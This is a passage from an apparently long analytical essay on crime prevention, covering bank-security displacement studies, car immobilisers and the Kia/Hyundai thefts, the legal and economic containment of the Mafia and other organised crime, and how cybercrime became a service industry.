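Much of the reduction came from blocking more attempts, with help from the police. Whether the Post Office's £2.2 million investment was worthwhile depends on which estimate is right. On the middle estimate, it earned about 50% a year, and on the lowest it would have needed some 20 years to break even.

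### Do robbers move to the bank next door?

*Bank Robberies and Physical Security in Switzerland* (Grandjean, 1990) compared 152 banks that had a robbery or attempted robbery between 1979 and 1985 with 152 banks in the same areas that did not. Bulletproof glass fully separated tellers from customers in 34% of the targeted banks and 65% of the others. Robbers succeeded in more than 89% of raids on banks without this protection and less than 37% of raids on banks with it.

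> 

Critics of such measures had predicted that robbers would turn to more violent methods. Grandjean found less violence at protected banks, where staff were injured, assaulted, tied up or taken hostage in 39% of raids, compared with 61% elsewhere. But gangs took hostages before the robbery in five of 13 raids on the best-protected banks, compared with only four of 80 raids on the others. Grandjean stressed that the numbers of hostage-takings were about equal and saw little sign of a new type of crime. Good protection may have prevented ordinary raids but not hostage-takings, though nine cases are too few to be sure.

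Robbers did not move to easier targets outside banking, such as post offices and railway ticket offices. The average take was about 120,000 Swiss francs at a bank, 28,000 at a post office and 12,000 at a station, so a robber would have had to rob ten stations to match one bank. Cash in transit offered more, about 150,000 francs, and may have drawn some robbers away from banks until carriers improved their security around 1983.

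Within banking, robbers did turn to branches that still had no glass. These made up almost half of the banks in 1979 and suffered 58% of the robberies. By 1985 they were only a quarter of the banks but still suffered 39%. An unprotected branch was about 1.4 times as likely to be robbed as a protected one in 1979, and about 1.9 times as likely in 1985. Although the glass made individual banks safer, Swiss bank robberies rose overall from 35 in 1982 to 47 in 1985, mostly because of lone robbers who seemed not to care about security.

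*The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) measures displacement more exactly, using the location of every bank in its Italian data from 2000 to 2009 and the dates of robberies and of decisions to hire or dismiss guards. Hiring a guard cut a bank's chance of robbery by 35% to 40%, but additional robberies at nearby banks without guards offset more than half of that reduction. Robberies did not increase at nearby banks with guards.

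This is much more displacement than most reviews of crime prevention report. Robbers can easily see a uniformed guard, and in a city another bank with about as much cash may be a minute's walk away. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni concluded that requiring guards at every bank could benefit society in some dense urban areas, where robbers would have no unguarded branch to move to. They thought that guards probably cost more than they were worth in most of the country.

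### The engine immobiliser

The European Union applied a rule of this kind to cars, requiring an electronic immobiliser in every new passenger car from October 1998. Thieves used to start cars without a key by hot-wiring them, which means connecting the ignition wires directly. An immobiliser blocks the car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. It is an example of built-in security, which is protection that comes as a standard part of a product.

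The rule created a natural experiment because it depended on when a car was built, not on how likely it was to be stolen. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) followed 24 popular models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. It compared cars built before and after the device became standard, adjusting for model, year of theft and the car's age, since age itself affects the risk of theft.

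Cars with immobilisers were 72% less likely to be stolen. Thefts of older cars without them rose by about 26%, although that estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard first estimated that the two effects together cut car theft by roughly half, but the published version of their paper, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowered this to 40%. Fitting the device cost about €50 per car, and preventing one theft required fitting it to 34 cars, for a total of €1,700. That is good value if a car theft costs its victim and the police several thousand euros.

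The immobiliser mainly made theft harder. Thieves now had to steal the key first, from a jacket in a restaurant or from the owner's home, or haul the car away on a truck. They could still turn to older cars without immobilisers, but fewer of these remained each year as drivers scrapped them. Thieves took about ten years to find a practical way round the device, which was to reprogram the car's electronics so that it would start without the original key. This required equipment and technical knowledge that an occasional thief was unlikely to have.

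Keyless systems, which manufacturers added for convenience, later removed much of the protection that immobilisers had provided. Keyless cars unlock and start when they detect the owner's key fob nearby. In a relay theft, one thief holds a radio device close to the house where the fob is, and the device relays the fob's signal to a second one beside the car. The car then responds as though the owner were standing next to it. Thieves no longer have to steal the key or defeat the immobiliser, even though it still works as designed.

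### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The United States did not have the European rule. By 2010 only about a third of cars on American roads had an immobiliser, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands. Some Hyundai and Kia models still lacked one during the Covid-19 pandemic, when thieves learned how to exploit this and the method spread on TikTok and other social media, according to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*.

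About two dozen models from 2011 to 2022 later qualified for a repair, so some of the vulnerable cars had been on the road for years before the thefts took off. Few people knew the method until free videos showed it, which made the cars much easier to steal. Hobbs's lock-picking method, which took great skill, had no such effect when it became public in 1851.

In the second half of 2023, owners made 11.7 theft claims for every 1,000 Hyundais and Kias insured for a year, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. Consumer Reports said this was more than eight times the rate for other makes.

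The manufacturers had begun offering a free software upgrade in February 2023 that stops the car from starting unless the owner's key or an identical copy is in the ignition. HLDI (2025), an American institute that studies insurance claims, found 46% fewer theft claims for cars with the upgrade than for cars without it. Claims for theft of the whole car, as opposed to parts or contents, were 52% lower, The Drive reported. Owners who get the upgrade may also be more careful about where they park, so the software may not account for the whole reduction.

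Vandalism claims were 61% more frequent for cars with the upgrade, according to IIHS. The upgrade came with a window sticker to warn thieves, but they could not see the software itself, and many probably broke a window or damaged the steering column before discovering that the car would not start. Owners of upgraded cars therefore had fewer thefts but more damage from failed attempts, much as post office staff in London had faced robbers who tried and failed.

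Adding protection to cars already on the road was slower and less reliable than building it in. By July 2024, 17 months after the software upgrade came out, about 40% of eligible cars still did not have it, according to Claims Journal's *Software Upgrades for Hyundai, Kia Help Cut Theft Rates, HLDI Research Finds* (2024). The software also works only if the driver locks the car with the fob, and many people use the switch on the door. Hyundai offered to pay for steering-wheel locks for owners of cars that could not take the upgrade.

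The American rate of motor vehicle theft fell to 197 per 100,000 people in 2025, 38.8% below its 2023 peak, according to Kiowa County Press' *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025*. These figures cover all makes, and the upgrade can explain only part of the fall.

### The security hypothesis and its rivals

Car theft, burglary and many other crimes fell in most rich countries from the 1990s onwards. The criminologists Graham Farrell, Nick Tilley and colleagues argue that more and better security was a main cause. They call this the security hypothesis, and cars are their central example. They also suggest that preventing car theft reduced other crimes, since young offenders often started by stealing cars and used them to commit other offences.

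Other researchers have attributed the fall in crime to larger prison populations, more police, stronger economies or an ageing population. Some point to the removal of lead from petrol, because lead can harm children's brains and may have made them more likely to offend as adults. Farrell and Tilley object that several of these explanations were designed for the United States, while crime also fell in countries that did not, for example, imprison many more people. This objection is weaker against the explanations based on lead and ageing, which affected many countries.

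The Dutch immobiliser study offers the clearest support for the security hypothesis. Van Ours and Vollaard found a sharp difference in thefts between cars built just before and just after immobilisers became standard, whereas a better economy or a larger police force should have reduced thefts of older and newer cars alike. The Hyundai and Kia thefts also support the hypothesis, since thieves singled out cars that lacked a protection most other new cars had.

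van Ours and Vollaard were nevertheless critical of the evidence that Farrell and colleagues had used. It came from a British survey in which car owners said what security their cars had, and on that basis 46% of cars had an immobiliser in 2006–07. The true share must have been at least 70%, because about that many cars dated from 1998 or later. Many owners evidently did not know that they had one, which makes the survey a poor basis for estimating what immobilisers achieved.

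The hypothesis has weaker support beyond cars, though there is some good evidence for homes. The Netherlands has required burglary-resistant doors and windows in new houses since 1999, and van Ours and Vollaard found in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* that this cut the annual burglary rate in those houses from 1.1% to 0.8%. But they knew of no study showing that burglar alarms, which many people buy, reduce burglary by themselves. British bank robbers earned little even though few branches had rising screens, and Swiss bank robbery rose while banks were installing bulletproof glass.

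The fall in American crime in 2025 is also difficult to explain by security alone. Robbery, burglary and larceny reached their lowest rates in 20 years, and motor vehicle theft fell by 23% in a single year. Drivers take around 25 years to replace nearly all the cars on the road, so newer cars with better protection cannot have caused such a fast fall.

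## How organised crime was contained, and where it was not

An organised crime group stays in business for years by selling illegal goods and services, such as drugs and gambling, and charging people for protection. Its customers rarely complain to the police, its victims are often afraid to, and it can usually replace members who go to prison. A group that collects from the same businesses every month also has far more to gain than a robber who empties a till once, so it can pay for bribes, lawyers and a good deal of violence.

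The American Mafia, or Cosa Nostra, was a collection of Italian-American crime "families" that dated from the 1920s, according to Finckenauer's *La Cosa Nostra in the United States*. *Beyond Goodfellas and The Godfather* (2020), a summary of work by the legal scholar James Jacobs, reports that they were in at least 24 cities at their height, with five families in New York. Governments took more than half a century to contain them, using methods quite unlike the screens and immobilisers that worked against robbers and car thieves.

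### Extortion and protection

The economist Thomas Schelling (1976), in *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?*, defined organised crime as a monopoly that criminals maintain through extortion. He thought extortion was its main business, rather than gambling or drugs. Bookmakers and drug dealers make good victims because they can't ask the police for help. Around 1950, senators investigated a Miami syndicate that sold racing results by wire to illegal bookmakers. The service was worth less than 5% of the bookmakers' net income, but the syndicate took about half of that income and used the local police to threaten anyone who refused to pay.

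Schelling also asked why gangsters monopolise some illegal trades and leave others alone. A ban keeps out law-abiding competitors, so it protects criminal suppliers much as a tariff protects a domestic industry, but only if the police enforce it to some extent. As Schelling pointed out in *Crime and Economics*, nobody could monopolise the sale of cigarettes to minors, because any 21-year-old could buy a packet and pass it on. Perfect enforcement would destroy the trade, so a criminal monopolist does best with a level of enforcement between these extremes.

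Illegal gambling in New York later turned out to be less monopolised than this account suggests. Most operators were small, short-lived businesses that competed with one another. One group tried to fix prices in sports bookmaking and failed because it could not find and coerce all the bookmakers.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta (1993), in *Sicilian Mafia*, instead described the Sicilian mafia as an industry that produces and sells private protection. The protection can be real. Gambetta (2000), in *Mafia*, quotes a Naples coachman who complained in 1863 that he had bought a useless horse because his protector, a member of the local camorra, was in jail. The protector used to check sales in the horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller. The coachman thought him "a great gentleman", partly because the protector had once helped him sell a blind horse as a good one.

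Gambetta explains the blind horse by the protector's interests. If every deal were honest, buyers and sellers would learn to trust each other and stop paying for protection. So the protector guarantees some sales and benefits when others go badly. It makes sense for each customer to pay, but everybody ends up with more cheating, higher costs and more murders.

Schelling thought the payment mainly buys relief from a threat that the gang itself makes, whereas Gambetta thought it can also buy help against cheats, thieves and competitors. These two kinds of payment are often hard to tell apart. Leopoldo Franchetti, a landowner who studied Sicily in 1876, thought that where criminals dominated most dealings, there was no real distinction between avoiding harm from them and gaining their friendship.

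The distinction still matters for policy because arresting an extortionist relieves the victims, while arresting someone who settles disputes and deters thieves leaves the customers looking for a replacement, unless the courts and police can do this instead. The mafia's origins support Gambetta on this point. The economist Oriana Bandiera describes how it first sold landowners protection that the state did not provide, and records from the 1880s show that it was strongest in towns that grew citrus fruit, a valuable crop that was easy to steal. Scalia (2016), in *Crime, Networks and Power*, objects that the theory neglects politics, since mafiosi also won public office or backed politicians who would protect them.

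### The repeal of Prohibition

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, which gave criminals a large and profitable market. Repeal let legal brewers and distillers back in, and Schelling says their competition swamped the criminal liquor trade. Repeal reduced what criminals could earn (the "take" in the attack condition) without requiring any convictions.

But repeal removed only one line of business. *The rise and fall of organized crime in the United States* (Jacobs, 2020) dates the peak of the families' power to the 1970s and 1980s, some forty years after repeal. By then they had influence over trade unions, trucking, construction and the New York waterfront. Schelling suspected that Prohibition had given them the money and organisation to expand into other crimes. Legalisation works by letting honest sellers compete, so it could not help much with crimes such as extortion,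 which no honest business can offer.

The federal government did little about the families for decades. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, disputed well into the 1960s that an American Mafia existed. Local police forces lacked the means for long investigations, and the families bribed some officers, prosecutors and judges.

### How prosecutors reached the bosses

A Mafia boss seldom committed crimes in person. He passed orders down through several ranks, and members who talked could expect to be killed. In *Busting the Mob*, Jacobs, Panarella and Worthington (1994) credit three legal tools with overcoming these protections.

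A 1968 law allowed investigators to tap telephones and hide microphones if a judge agreed that they had probable cause and no other adequate means of getting the evidence. Each order lasted up to 30 days unless a judge extended it. Agents had to stop listening if a conversation proved irrelevant. Recordings let prosecutors use a boss's own words against him. The evidence against John Gotti, head of New York's Gambino family, included recorded conversations in his social club and in an apartment above it.

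The Witness Security Program, which Congress authorised in 1970, gave witnesses new names, homes and jobs. Until the trials of the 1980s, only one member, Joseph Valachi in 1963, had publicly broken the code of silence. Many others followed, and the best known was Gotti's deputy, Salvatore Gravano, who admitted to 19 murders as part of his deal with the government.

The third tool was the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), also passed in 1970. Before RICO, prosecutors had to try each crime more or less separately. The act made it an offence to run or take part in an "enterprise", such as a crime family, through a pattern of racketeering, which means at least two serious crimes within ten years. Prosecutors could therefore try a whole family together, describe its history and ranks to the jury, and charge one member with murder and another with drug dealing in the same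 case. Each RICO count carried up to 20 years in prison.

These laws reinforced one another. Long sentences under RICO gave defendants a strong reason to testify, and witness protection allowed them to survive doing so. Harsher punishment for one member thus made punishment of the others more likely.

Prosecutors took about ten years to start using RICO widely. Selwyn Raab, who covered organised crime for The New York Times, told The Jerusalem Post that prosecutors and the FBI "were afraid to use it". In 1979 James Kossler, who coordinated the FBI's organised crime investigations in New York, attended a summer course taught by the law's main author, Robert Blakey. Kossler then assigned a team to each of the city's five families to identify its members and the trades it controlled. By the mid-1980s the FBI's New York office had 165 agents working on organised crime.

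The best-known result was the Commission case of 1985–86. The Commission was a committee of bosses that settled disputes between families, and prosecutors charged it as an enterprise in its own right. The appeal court in *U.S. v. Langella* summarised the central accusation as extortion over concrete-pouring jobs worth more than $2 million. The bosses on trial were each sentenced to 100 years. Evidence of the cooperation that had helped the families keep order let the government convict several leaders at once.

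Courts convicted 19 bosses, 13 underbosses and 43 crew chiefs between 1981 and 1988, according to figures the FBI's director gave the Senate. Jacobs and colleagues list 23 bosses convicted by 1992, in nearly every city with a known crime family. They were careful about what this proved, because nobody had reliable data on the families' wealth or power, or on how quickly new leaders replaced those in prison.

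Jacobs and colleagues also discuss an explanation from Ronald Goldstock, who ran New York State's organised crime task force. Goldstock thought that the Mafia was decaying from within, because Italian neighbourhoods were breaking up and a greedier generation had less loyalty to the families. The willingness of so many members to testify is consistent with this explanation, but they may also have testified to avoid long sentences. Jacobs and colleagues suspected that the explanation romanticised earlier gangsters somewhat. In *Cosa Nostra*, Jacobs and Gouldin (1999) later judged the whole campaign a success and a model for action against other groups.

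RICO harmed civil liberties. In a trial of 20 or more people for different crimes, jurors may find it hard to keep the evidence against each defendant separate. Prosecutors also used RICO against people with no link to organised crime, and companies used its civil provisions to sue one another.

### Money and unions

Prosecutors also went after the families' income. American banks have had to report large cash transactions since 1970, which makes illegal cash harder to spend and gives investigators a trail to follow. In 1986, Congress made it a federal crime to launder money, which means to disguise the origin of criminal income. RICO added heavy fines and let courts confiscate property that defendants had bought with criminal income.

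It is unclear how much these measures hurt the Mafia. Jacobs and colleagues thought that confiscation, fines and million-dollar legal bills must have strained the families' finances, but doubted that a boss could be bankrupted. Laundering controls have worked poorly worldwide. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system.

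Controlling a union was worth more to a crime family than most single crimes, because the family could threaten any employer with a strike. RICO's civil provisions let the government ask a judge to put a union under an outside trustee, who could investigate officials and remove them without a criminal conviction. The government filed the first such case in 1982 over Local 560, a New Jersey branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. The judge found that a group linked to the Genovese family had ruled the local through fear for about 25 years. In 1963 a man was murdered the morning after he opposed the leadership at a meeting, and the evidence suggested that nobody had raised the killing at a meeting since at least 1965.

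The family tried to keep control of the union. In 1984 the judge ordered the removal of the union's board, but appeals delayed this for two years. Meanwhile, a hidden microphone recorded a Genovese captain telling a board member to "let Mike run the show", meaning Michael Sciarra, the union's new president. Before the 1988 election a judge barred Sciarra from standing, so his brother ran instead and won, and the new board gave Sciarra a job. By 1990, eight years after the government filed the case, the judge had concluded that Sciarra was in effect still president and banned him from any position of trust. Jacobs and colleagues describe the results of union trusteeships in general as mixed.

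### New York's rubbish collectors

Prosecution could remove the people who ran a trade captured by organised crime, but the trade might continue much as before. In 1956 New York City stopped collecting rubbish from businesses, which gave private firms about 52,000 new customers. Cosa Nostra quickly organised the firms into a cartel. *New York City as Organized Crime Fighter* (Jacobs and Hortis, 1998) describes how each customer "belonged" to one firm, and no other firm could compete for that customer.

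Four trade associations, two under the Genovese family and two under the Gambinos, met weekly to settle disputes. A firm that took another's customer had to pay 30 to 35 times the monthly income from that customer. Firms that refused to cooperate risked having their trucks burned, and on Long Island a member of organised crime murdered one haulier. Most firms were accomplices as well as victims, since the cartel let them overcharge their customers.

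Earlier attempts to break up the cartel had failed. In 1974 Brooklyn prosecutors charged 55 firms, but the city's consumer department still gave them licences, although it could have refused applicants of bad character. The maximum price it set to protect customers became the price that every firm charged. Using data from 1978 to 1985, Reuter (1993) found in *Cartage Industry in New York* that agreements to divide up customers had survived both policing and regulation, and had raised prices by as much as 50%.

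In the 1990s the city combined prosecution with regulation. A detective spent three years posing as a relative of a haulier whose truck had been set on fire, and in 1995 the Manhattan district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, charged 23 firms, 17 people and all four associations. He told the city council that indictments "alone cannot do the whole job". In 1996 the city created a Trade Waste Commission, which had its own lawyers, accountants and 30 police detectives and could refuse a firm a licence because of its links to organised crime. The same law let customers cancel existing contracts at 30 days' notice unless the firm obtained a waiver. The Commission told customers how to get competing bids, and large national companies entered the market.

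Prices fell quickly:

| Service | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per cubic yard of waste | $14.70 | $8.70 |
| World Trade Center, annual bill | $3 million | $600,000 |
| Columbia Presbyterian Hospital, annual bill | $1.2 million | $480,000 |
| Fulton Fish Market, price per cubic yard | $46 | $9.50 |

Jacobs and Hortis put the total saving at more than $330 million a year, while the Commission's budget was about $2.5 million. These are before-and-after figures, many from the Commission itself, and the budget leaves out the cost of the criminal investigation. But prices had been high for forty years and then fell by 41% within about a year, which a change in fuel or labour costs could hardly explain. The old price was 69% above the new one, a somewhat bigger mark-up than Reuter had estimated.

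The city had used a similar approach in the Fulton Fish Market, where licensing and background checks cut loading fees by 70%. In both trades, the city restored competition, which made the business less profitable for criminals, much as the repeal of Prohibition had done for alcohol. This approach needed a legal trade that honest firms could enter and police who could protect them.

### Italy's prosecutions and Addiopizzo

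Italian prosecutors also struggled to prove what mafia bosses had done, and Sicilian courts often acquitted them for lack of evidence. A law of September 1982 made it a crime to belong to a mafia-type association, defined by its members' use of intimidation and the silence it produces. The law also let courts confiscate property if a suspect could not show a lawful source for it. The mafia had murdered Pio La Torre, one of the law's sponsors, that April, but parliament passed the law only after the mafia had also killed Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, the state's senior official in Palermo.

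The new law was the basis for the Palermo maxi-trial of 1986–87, which had nearly 500 defendants. The main witness was Tommaso Buscetta, a mafioso who talked after rivals murdered members of his family. Gambetta uses his case to show that too much violence can break the silence it is meant to enforce. The court convicted more than 300 people, and Italy's highest court upheld most of the verdicts in January 1992. Within six months the mafia murdered the two magistrates most closely associated with the case, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. The government sent troops to Sicily and made prison conditions harsher for mafia bosses, and in January 1993 police caught the head of the Sicilian mafia, Salvatore Riina.

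Homicides in Italy fell from more than 1,900 in 1991 to fewer than 350 a year in the early 2020s, and a decline in mafia killings accounts for a good part of this. Extortion may not have fallen as much, because a mafia with a strong enough reputation can collect money without killing anyone.

The *pizzo*, as Sicilians call protection money, is hard to refuse alone. Libero Grassi, a clothing manufacturer in Palermo, announced in a newspaper in 1991 that he would not pay, and the mafia shot him that August. In 2004 a group of young people put up stickers across the city with the message that a people who pay the *pizzo* have no dignity. They founded Addiopizzo ("goodbye, *pizzo*"), which asked consumers to buy from businesses that publicly refused to pay. It published its first list of about 100 such businesses in 2006, and the list later grew to more than 1,000.

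Businesses are safer refusing extortion together because the mafia cannot easily punish so many of them, and each attempt at extortion is more likely to produce a witness. Customers' support also gives them some income in return for the risk. Collective refusal reduces the mafia's income and makes extortionists more likely to be punished, but it depends on police who will act on a complaint. The list of businesses that refuse to pay is weak evidence of how much extortion has fallen, since those the mafia had never approached could join most easily, and nobody has a reliable count of those that still pay.

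### Groups that moved and markets that survived

An earlier Italian crackdown drove at least 500 mafiosi to the United States. In 1926 Mussolini's prefect Cesare Mori besieged the Sicilian town of Gangi with 800 men, then raided 28 other mafia strongholds. In *The Departed*, Anelli, Pinotti and Porreca (2025) divided American cities into more than 8,000 small areas and identified those where migrants from the raided towns already lived in 1920, assuming that fugitives would join people from home.

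Of the Mafia leaders whom federal agents had identified by 1959, 63% had lived in the areas linked to the raided towns, compared with an average of 11% in random samples of other Sicilian neighbourhoods. In Chicago, homicides rose by about 20% more in the linked areas than in comparable ones immediately after 1926. Migrants from mafia strongholds may have had criminal connections before the raids, so the first comparison cannot show how much the fugitives themselves contributed. The timing of the Chicago homicides is better evidence that the fugitives had an effect.

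Anelli and colleagues also found that by 2000–2010 household incomes in these neighbourhoods were about $8,800 higher than in comparable ones. They suggest that criminals had invested their profits locally, which might help to explain why communities tolerated them. Other research they cite found the opposite effect, including a study that found a 16% loss of income per person in Apulia, in southern Italy, after organised crime arrived. They also cite evidence that organised crime grew in El Salvador when the United States deported Salvadoran gang members.

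When one group declines, others may take over. While the Italian state concentrated on the Sicilian mafia, the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria became one of Europe's main cocaine importers. It recruits mostly blood relatives, who are less likely to testify against one another.

Containment failed most clearly in drug markets. From the early 1980s to the 2000s, the number of people incarcerated in the United States for drug offences rose roughly tenfold, yet the retail prices of cocaine and heroin fell by more than half. If enforcement had made the drugs much scarcer, prices should have risen. Dealers are easy to replace as long as customers keep buying. And because the trade is illegal, a city cannot invite honest competitors into it, as New York did with rubbish collection.

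Crackdowns can also make violence worse if the state is too weak to complete them. Mexico began using its army against the drug cartels at the end of 2006, and homicides roughly tripled between 2007 and 2011. Arresting or killing leaders left their deputies and rivals to fight over the business, while many local police forces and courts were too corrupt or too weak to keep order.

Even a capable state may not want to act. The United States could have pursued the Mafia seriously long before the late 1970s, and several Italian governments found mafia votes useful. Gambetta notes that Fascism partly suppressed the mafia because it did not need those votes, but adds that most Italians would prefer the mafia to Fascism. A democracy has to use enough force to be effective without endangering civil liberties.

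Containing organised crime also requires help from abroad when criminals work across borders. In the Pizza Connection case of the 1980s, American, Italian, Swiss, Brazilian and Spanish agencies together closed down a drug and money-laundering network that linked the Sicilian and American mafias. Prosecutors have rarely had that kind of cooperation against ransomware gangs and scam compounds in countries that shelter them.

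## How cybercrime became an industry, 1990s to 2022

Today's ransomware gangs rely on suppliers who hardly existed in the early 1990s. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the first cybercriminals as a small group of skilled enthusiasts. They met on electronic bulletin boards, wrote their own tools and broke into company and government networks, often with surprising success. When the web brought in more people in the 1990s, beginners known as "skids" started out running other people's tools with little idea of how they worked.

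Online crime became a serious industry after about 2004. Moore, Clayton and Anderson (2009) attribute much of the earlier trouble online to amateurs who defaced websites and wrote malicious software for bragging rights. Some early offenders did steal money. In 1994 Vladimir Levin, working from St Petersburg, moved more than $10 million out of customer accounts at the American bank Citibank, which recovered all but about $400,000.

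Hughes and colleagues attribute the change to what was profitable to sell. The early tools were hard to use, so buyers also paid for help setting them up and running them. As the tools became more standardised, sellers found they could earn more by running the tools themselves and charging for the result. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, a trade in which specialists sell or rent each step of a cybercrime to other criminals.

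### The steps that criminals can buy

Offenders can buy the initial access they need to other people's computers. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) describes "pay-per-install" services, which charged about $130 to put a customer's malicious software on 1,000 computers in the United States and as little as $3 for 1,000 in China. Other sellers offer access to a particular company, which costs far more per machine but suits criminals seeking a large ransom.

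The next purchase is infrastructure, such as a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The botnet's owner can rent it out for sending spam, stealing passwords or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. The owners of the infected machines bear most of the cost because they pay for the hardware and electricity. Anderson and colleagues cite an upper estimate of 50 cents in income per machine per year, or about $190 a week for a botnet of 20,000 machines.

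Botnets are also cheap to replace. Anderson and colleagues assume an average pay-per-install price of $50 per thousand machines. At that price, an owner who lost all 20,000 machines could replace them for $1,000, or about five weeks' income. Cleaning up infected computers therefore does little lasting damage to the business as long as suppliers keep selling new infections.

The criminal also needs malicious software suited to the crime. Ransomware developers usually lend theirs to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. DarkSide, the group behind the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, took between 10% and 25% of each ransom, charging lower rates on larger payments. This let affiliates start without paying for the software upfront.

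Suppliers provide customer support because a client who cannot get the software to work will switch to another supplier. Much of this work is tedious. *Crime is boring*, a study of how cybercrime became industrialised, describes maintenance jobs that criminals outsource to poorly paid contractors. Internal messages leaked from the ransomware gang Conti in February 2022 showed that it had salaried programmers, testers and recruiters, some on $2,000 a month or less.

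The last step, the cash-out, has often been the hardest. Specialists sell this service too, recruiting money mules or moving cryptocurrency through a series of accounts. In 2010 the FBI arrested members of a ring that used Zeus, a program that records what people type, to steal bank passwords. The FBI said the ring tried to steal $220 million and got $70 million.

Buying these services reduces c, the attacker's cost, most of all for newcomers, who no longer have to learn every skill or build every tool. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, makes the same point about lower barriers to entry. But many criminals then depend on the same few suppliers, so the police can disrupt many crimes by arresting one supplier.

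This trade works even though the sellers are thieves, the buyers often do not know their real names, and neither can sue. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and protectors, some of whom work together in what amount to firms. Online forums reduce the risk of cheating by rating sellers, holding payments until the goods arrive, and banning people who break agreements. Gambetta argued that the Sicilian mafia settled disputes between people who could not go to court. Forum administrators do part of the same job, although they can seldom threaten anyone with violence.

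The division of labour also means that many attackers need little skill. But Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observed that victims and others describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, even very ordinary ones. The exaggeration resembles nineteenth-century talk of "scientific" burglars, and probably has similar motives, since a company looks less careless if its attacker seems highly skilled.

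### Old wine in new bottles?

Criminologists were already arguing in 2001 about whether cybercrime was new. In *Virtual Criminality: Old Wine in New Bottles?* (2001), Grabosky argued that it was basically the same as familiar crime and differed mostly in the medium. Share fraud was one of his examples. In an essay that the Australian Institute of Criminology republished, he wrote that online fraudsters still lied about what a share was worth or manipulated its price. But he accepted that the technology might be more efficient than anything before it, and that wider connections meant more potential victims and offenders.

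Others thought this understated the change. Wanda Capeller, in an article that Norrie introduced in *Dialogue and Debate*, argued that the internet had produced new forms of crime and that criminology needed a new framework for them. An Australian police paper, *The challenge of the forensic investigation of computer crime* (2001), compared the challenge computer crime posed to policing with the arrival of the telephone and the motor car.

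In *Secrets and Lies* (2000), the security technologist Bruce Schneier named three differences between online attacks and older crimes: automation, action at a distance, and methods that spread as copyable software.

Automation lets a criminal profit from attacks that nearly always fail. In Schneier's example, a pickpocket whose trick worked once in 100,000 attempts couldn't make a living, but a computer can make 100,000 attempts. Suppose an attempt costs a hundredth of a cent and a success brings in $100. The attack then stays profitable until defenders block 99.9999% of attempts. Burglary is much harder to repeat at this scale. The gang that robbed Walker's jewellery shop in 1865 watched it for seven weeks, and would have had to start again for the next shop. A motorised dialling machine can try every combination on a safe, but somebody has to bring it to the safe and stay until it finishes.

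**Action at a distance** mainly makes criminals less likely to be punished. Walker's burglars had to post lookouts for the police, and bank robbers risk capture on every raid. In 2000 the ILoveYou worm, a program that copied itself by email, spread around the world from the Philippines. Prosecutors there dropped the charges against its author because the country had no law against what he had done.

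American bank robbers of the early 1930s exploited borders by driving across state lines, and Congress responded by making bank robbery a federal crime. No international police force has comparable authority over cybercrime, so the advantage of operating across borders is now much harder to remove. But a remote thief usually needs an accomplice to collect the money, and the accomplice can be caught.

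The Kia and Hyundai thefts are a partial precedent for how cybercrime methods spread. Thieves learned the method from online videos, but they still had to carry it out themselves. With software, the program does the skilled part, and a buyer may not understand it at all. Defenders also benefit from the ease of copying software. Chubb could not improve the locks it had already sold, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in days, though many owners will be slow to install it.

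*Criminal Law in Cyberspace* (2001), a law review article, reached a similar view. It listed five constraints on crime: legal sanctions, the cost of committing it, social norms, physical risk, and "architecture" (how the surroundings are built). It argued that each may be weaker online. All except social norms affect the attacker's costs, the chance of being blocked or the expected punishment.

Grabosky was right about what offenders want and which offences they commit, since most cybercrime is still theft, fraud or extortion. But the argument from history depends on whether the methods that contained earlier crime will work again, and the differences Schneier identified matter more to that question. A criminal in a country that will not arrest him doesn't face the real chance of prison that robbers and Mafia bosses did, so defenders have to rely more heavily on the other three levers.

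### Why most people are not robbed

Most internet users get through a typical year without a loss, which is surprising because attacks are cheap and many users have weak passwords and ignore security advice. Anderson and colleagues cite one estimate that criminals trick only about 0.4% of users a year into giving away a password on a fake website.

Florêncio and Herley tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Security experts often assume that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, because an attacker will keep looking until he finds it. That is fair for one determined attacker with one target. But somebody who attacks a million people at once has to make a profit overall, so his success depends on the total effort needed to get past everyone's defences. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding it out for a million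 users would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, added that there are too few attackers for most people to have one who persistently targets them personally. Even with two million attackers for two billion users, which would make cybercriminals about a third as common as software developers, there would be 1,000 users for each attacker.

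Attackers can reach everybody only with what Herley calls scalable attacks, such as mass phishing emails, in which doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Such attacks are conspicuous, so they attract both defenders and rival criminals. Most other methods require some work on each victim. In the "Stuck in London" scam, for example, a thief takes over an email account and writes to the owner's friends one at a time, asking for emergency money.

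An attacker who works on victims individually has to choose them well, which is hard. Suppose one user in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and one attempt in 20 must succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Herley compares this with mammograms, which detect 94% of cancers and wrongly flag 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of about 14. A test that accurate, applied to a million users, would pick out 94 of the 100 profitable targets along with about 65,000 others, so only about one attack in 700 would be profitable.

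This obstacle depends on the cost of each attempt. If that cost fell to a tenth, the attacker would need only one success in 200, and a sign 50 times as common among profitable targets as among others would be enough. People who are not worth attacking now would become worth attacking, even if their defences got no worse.

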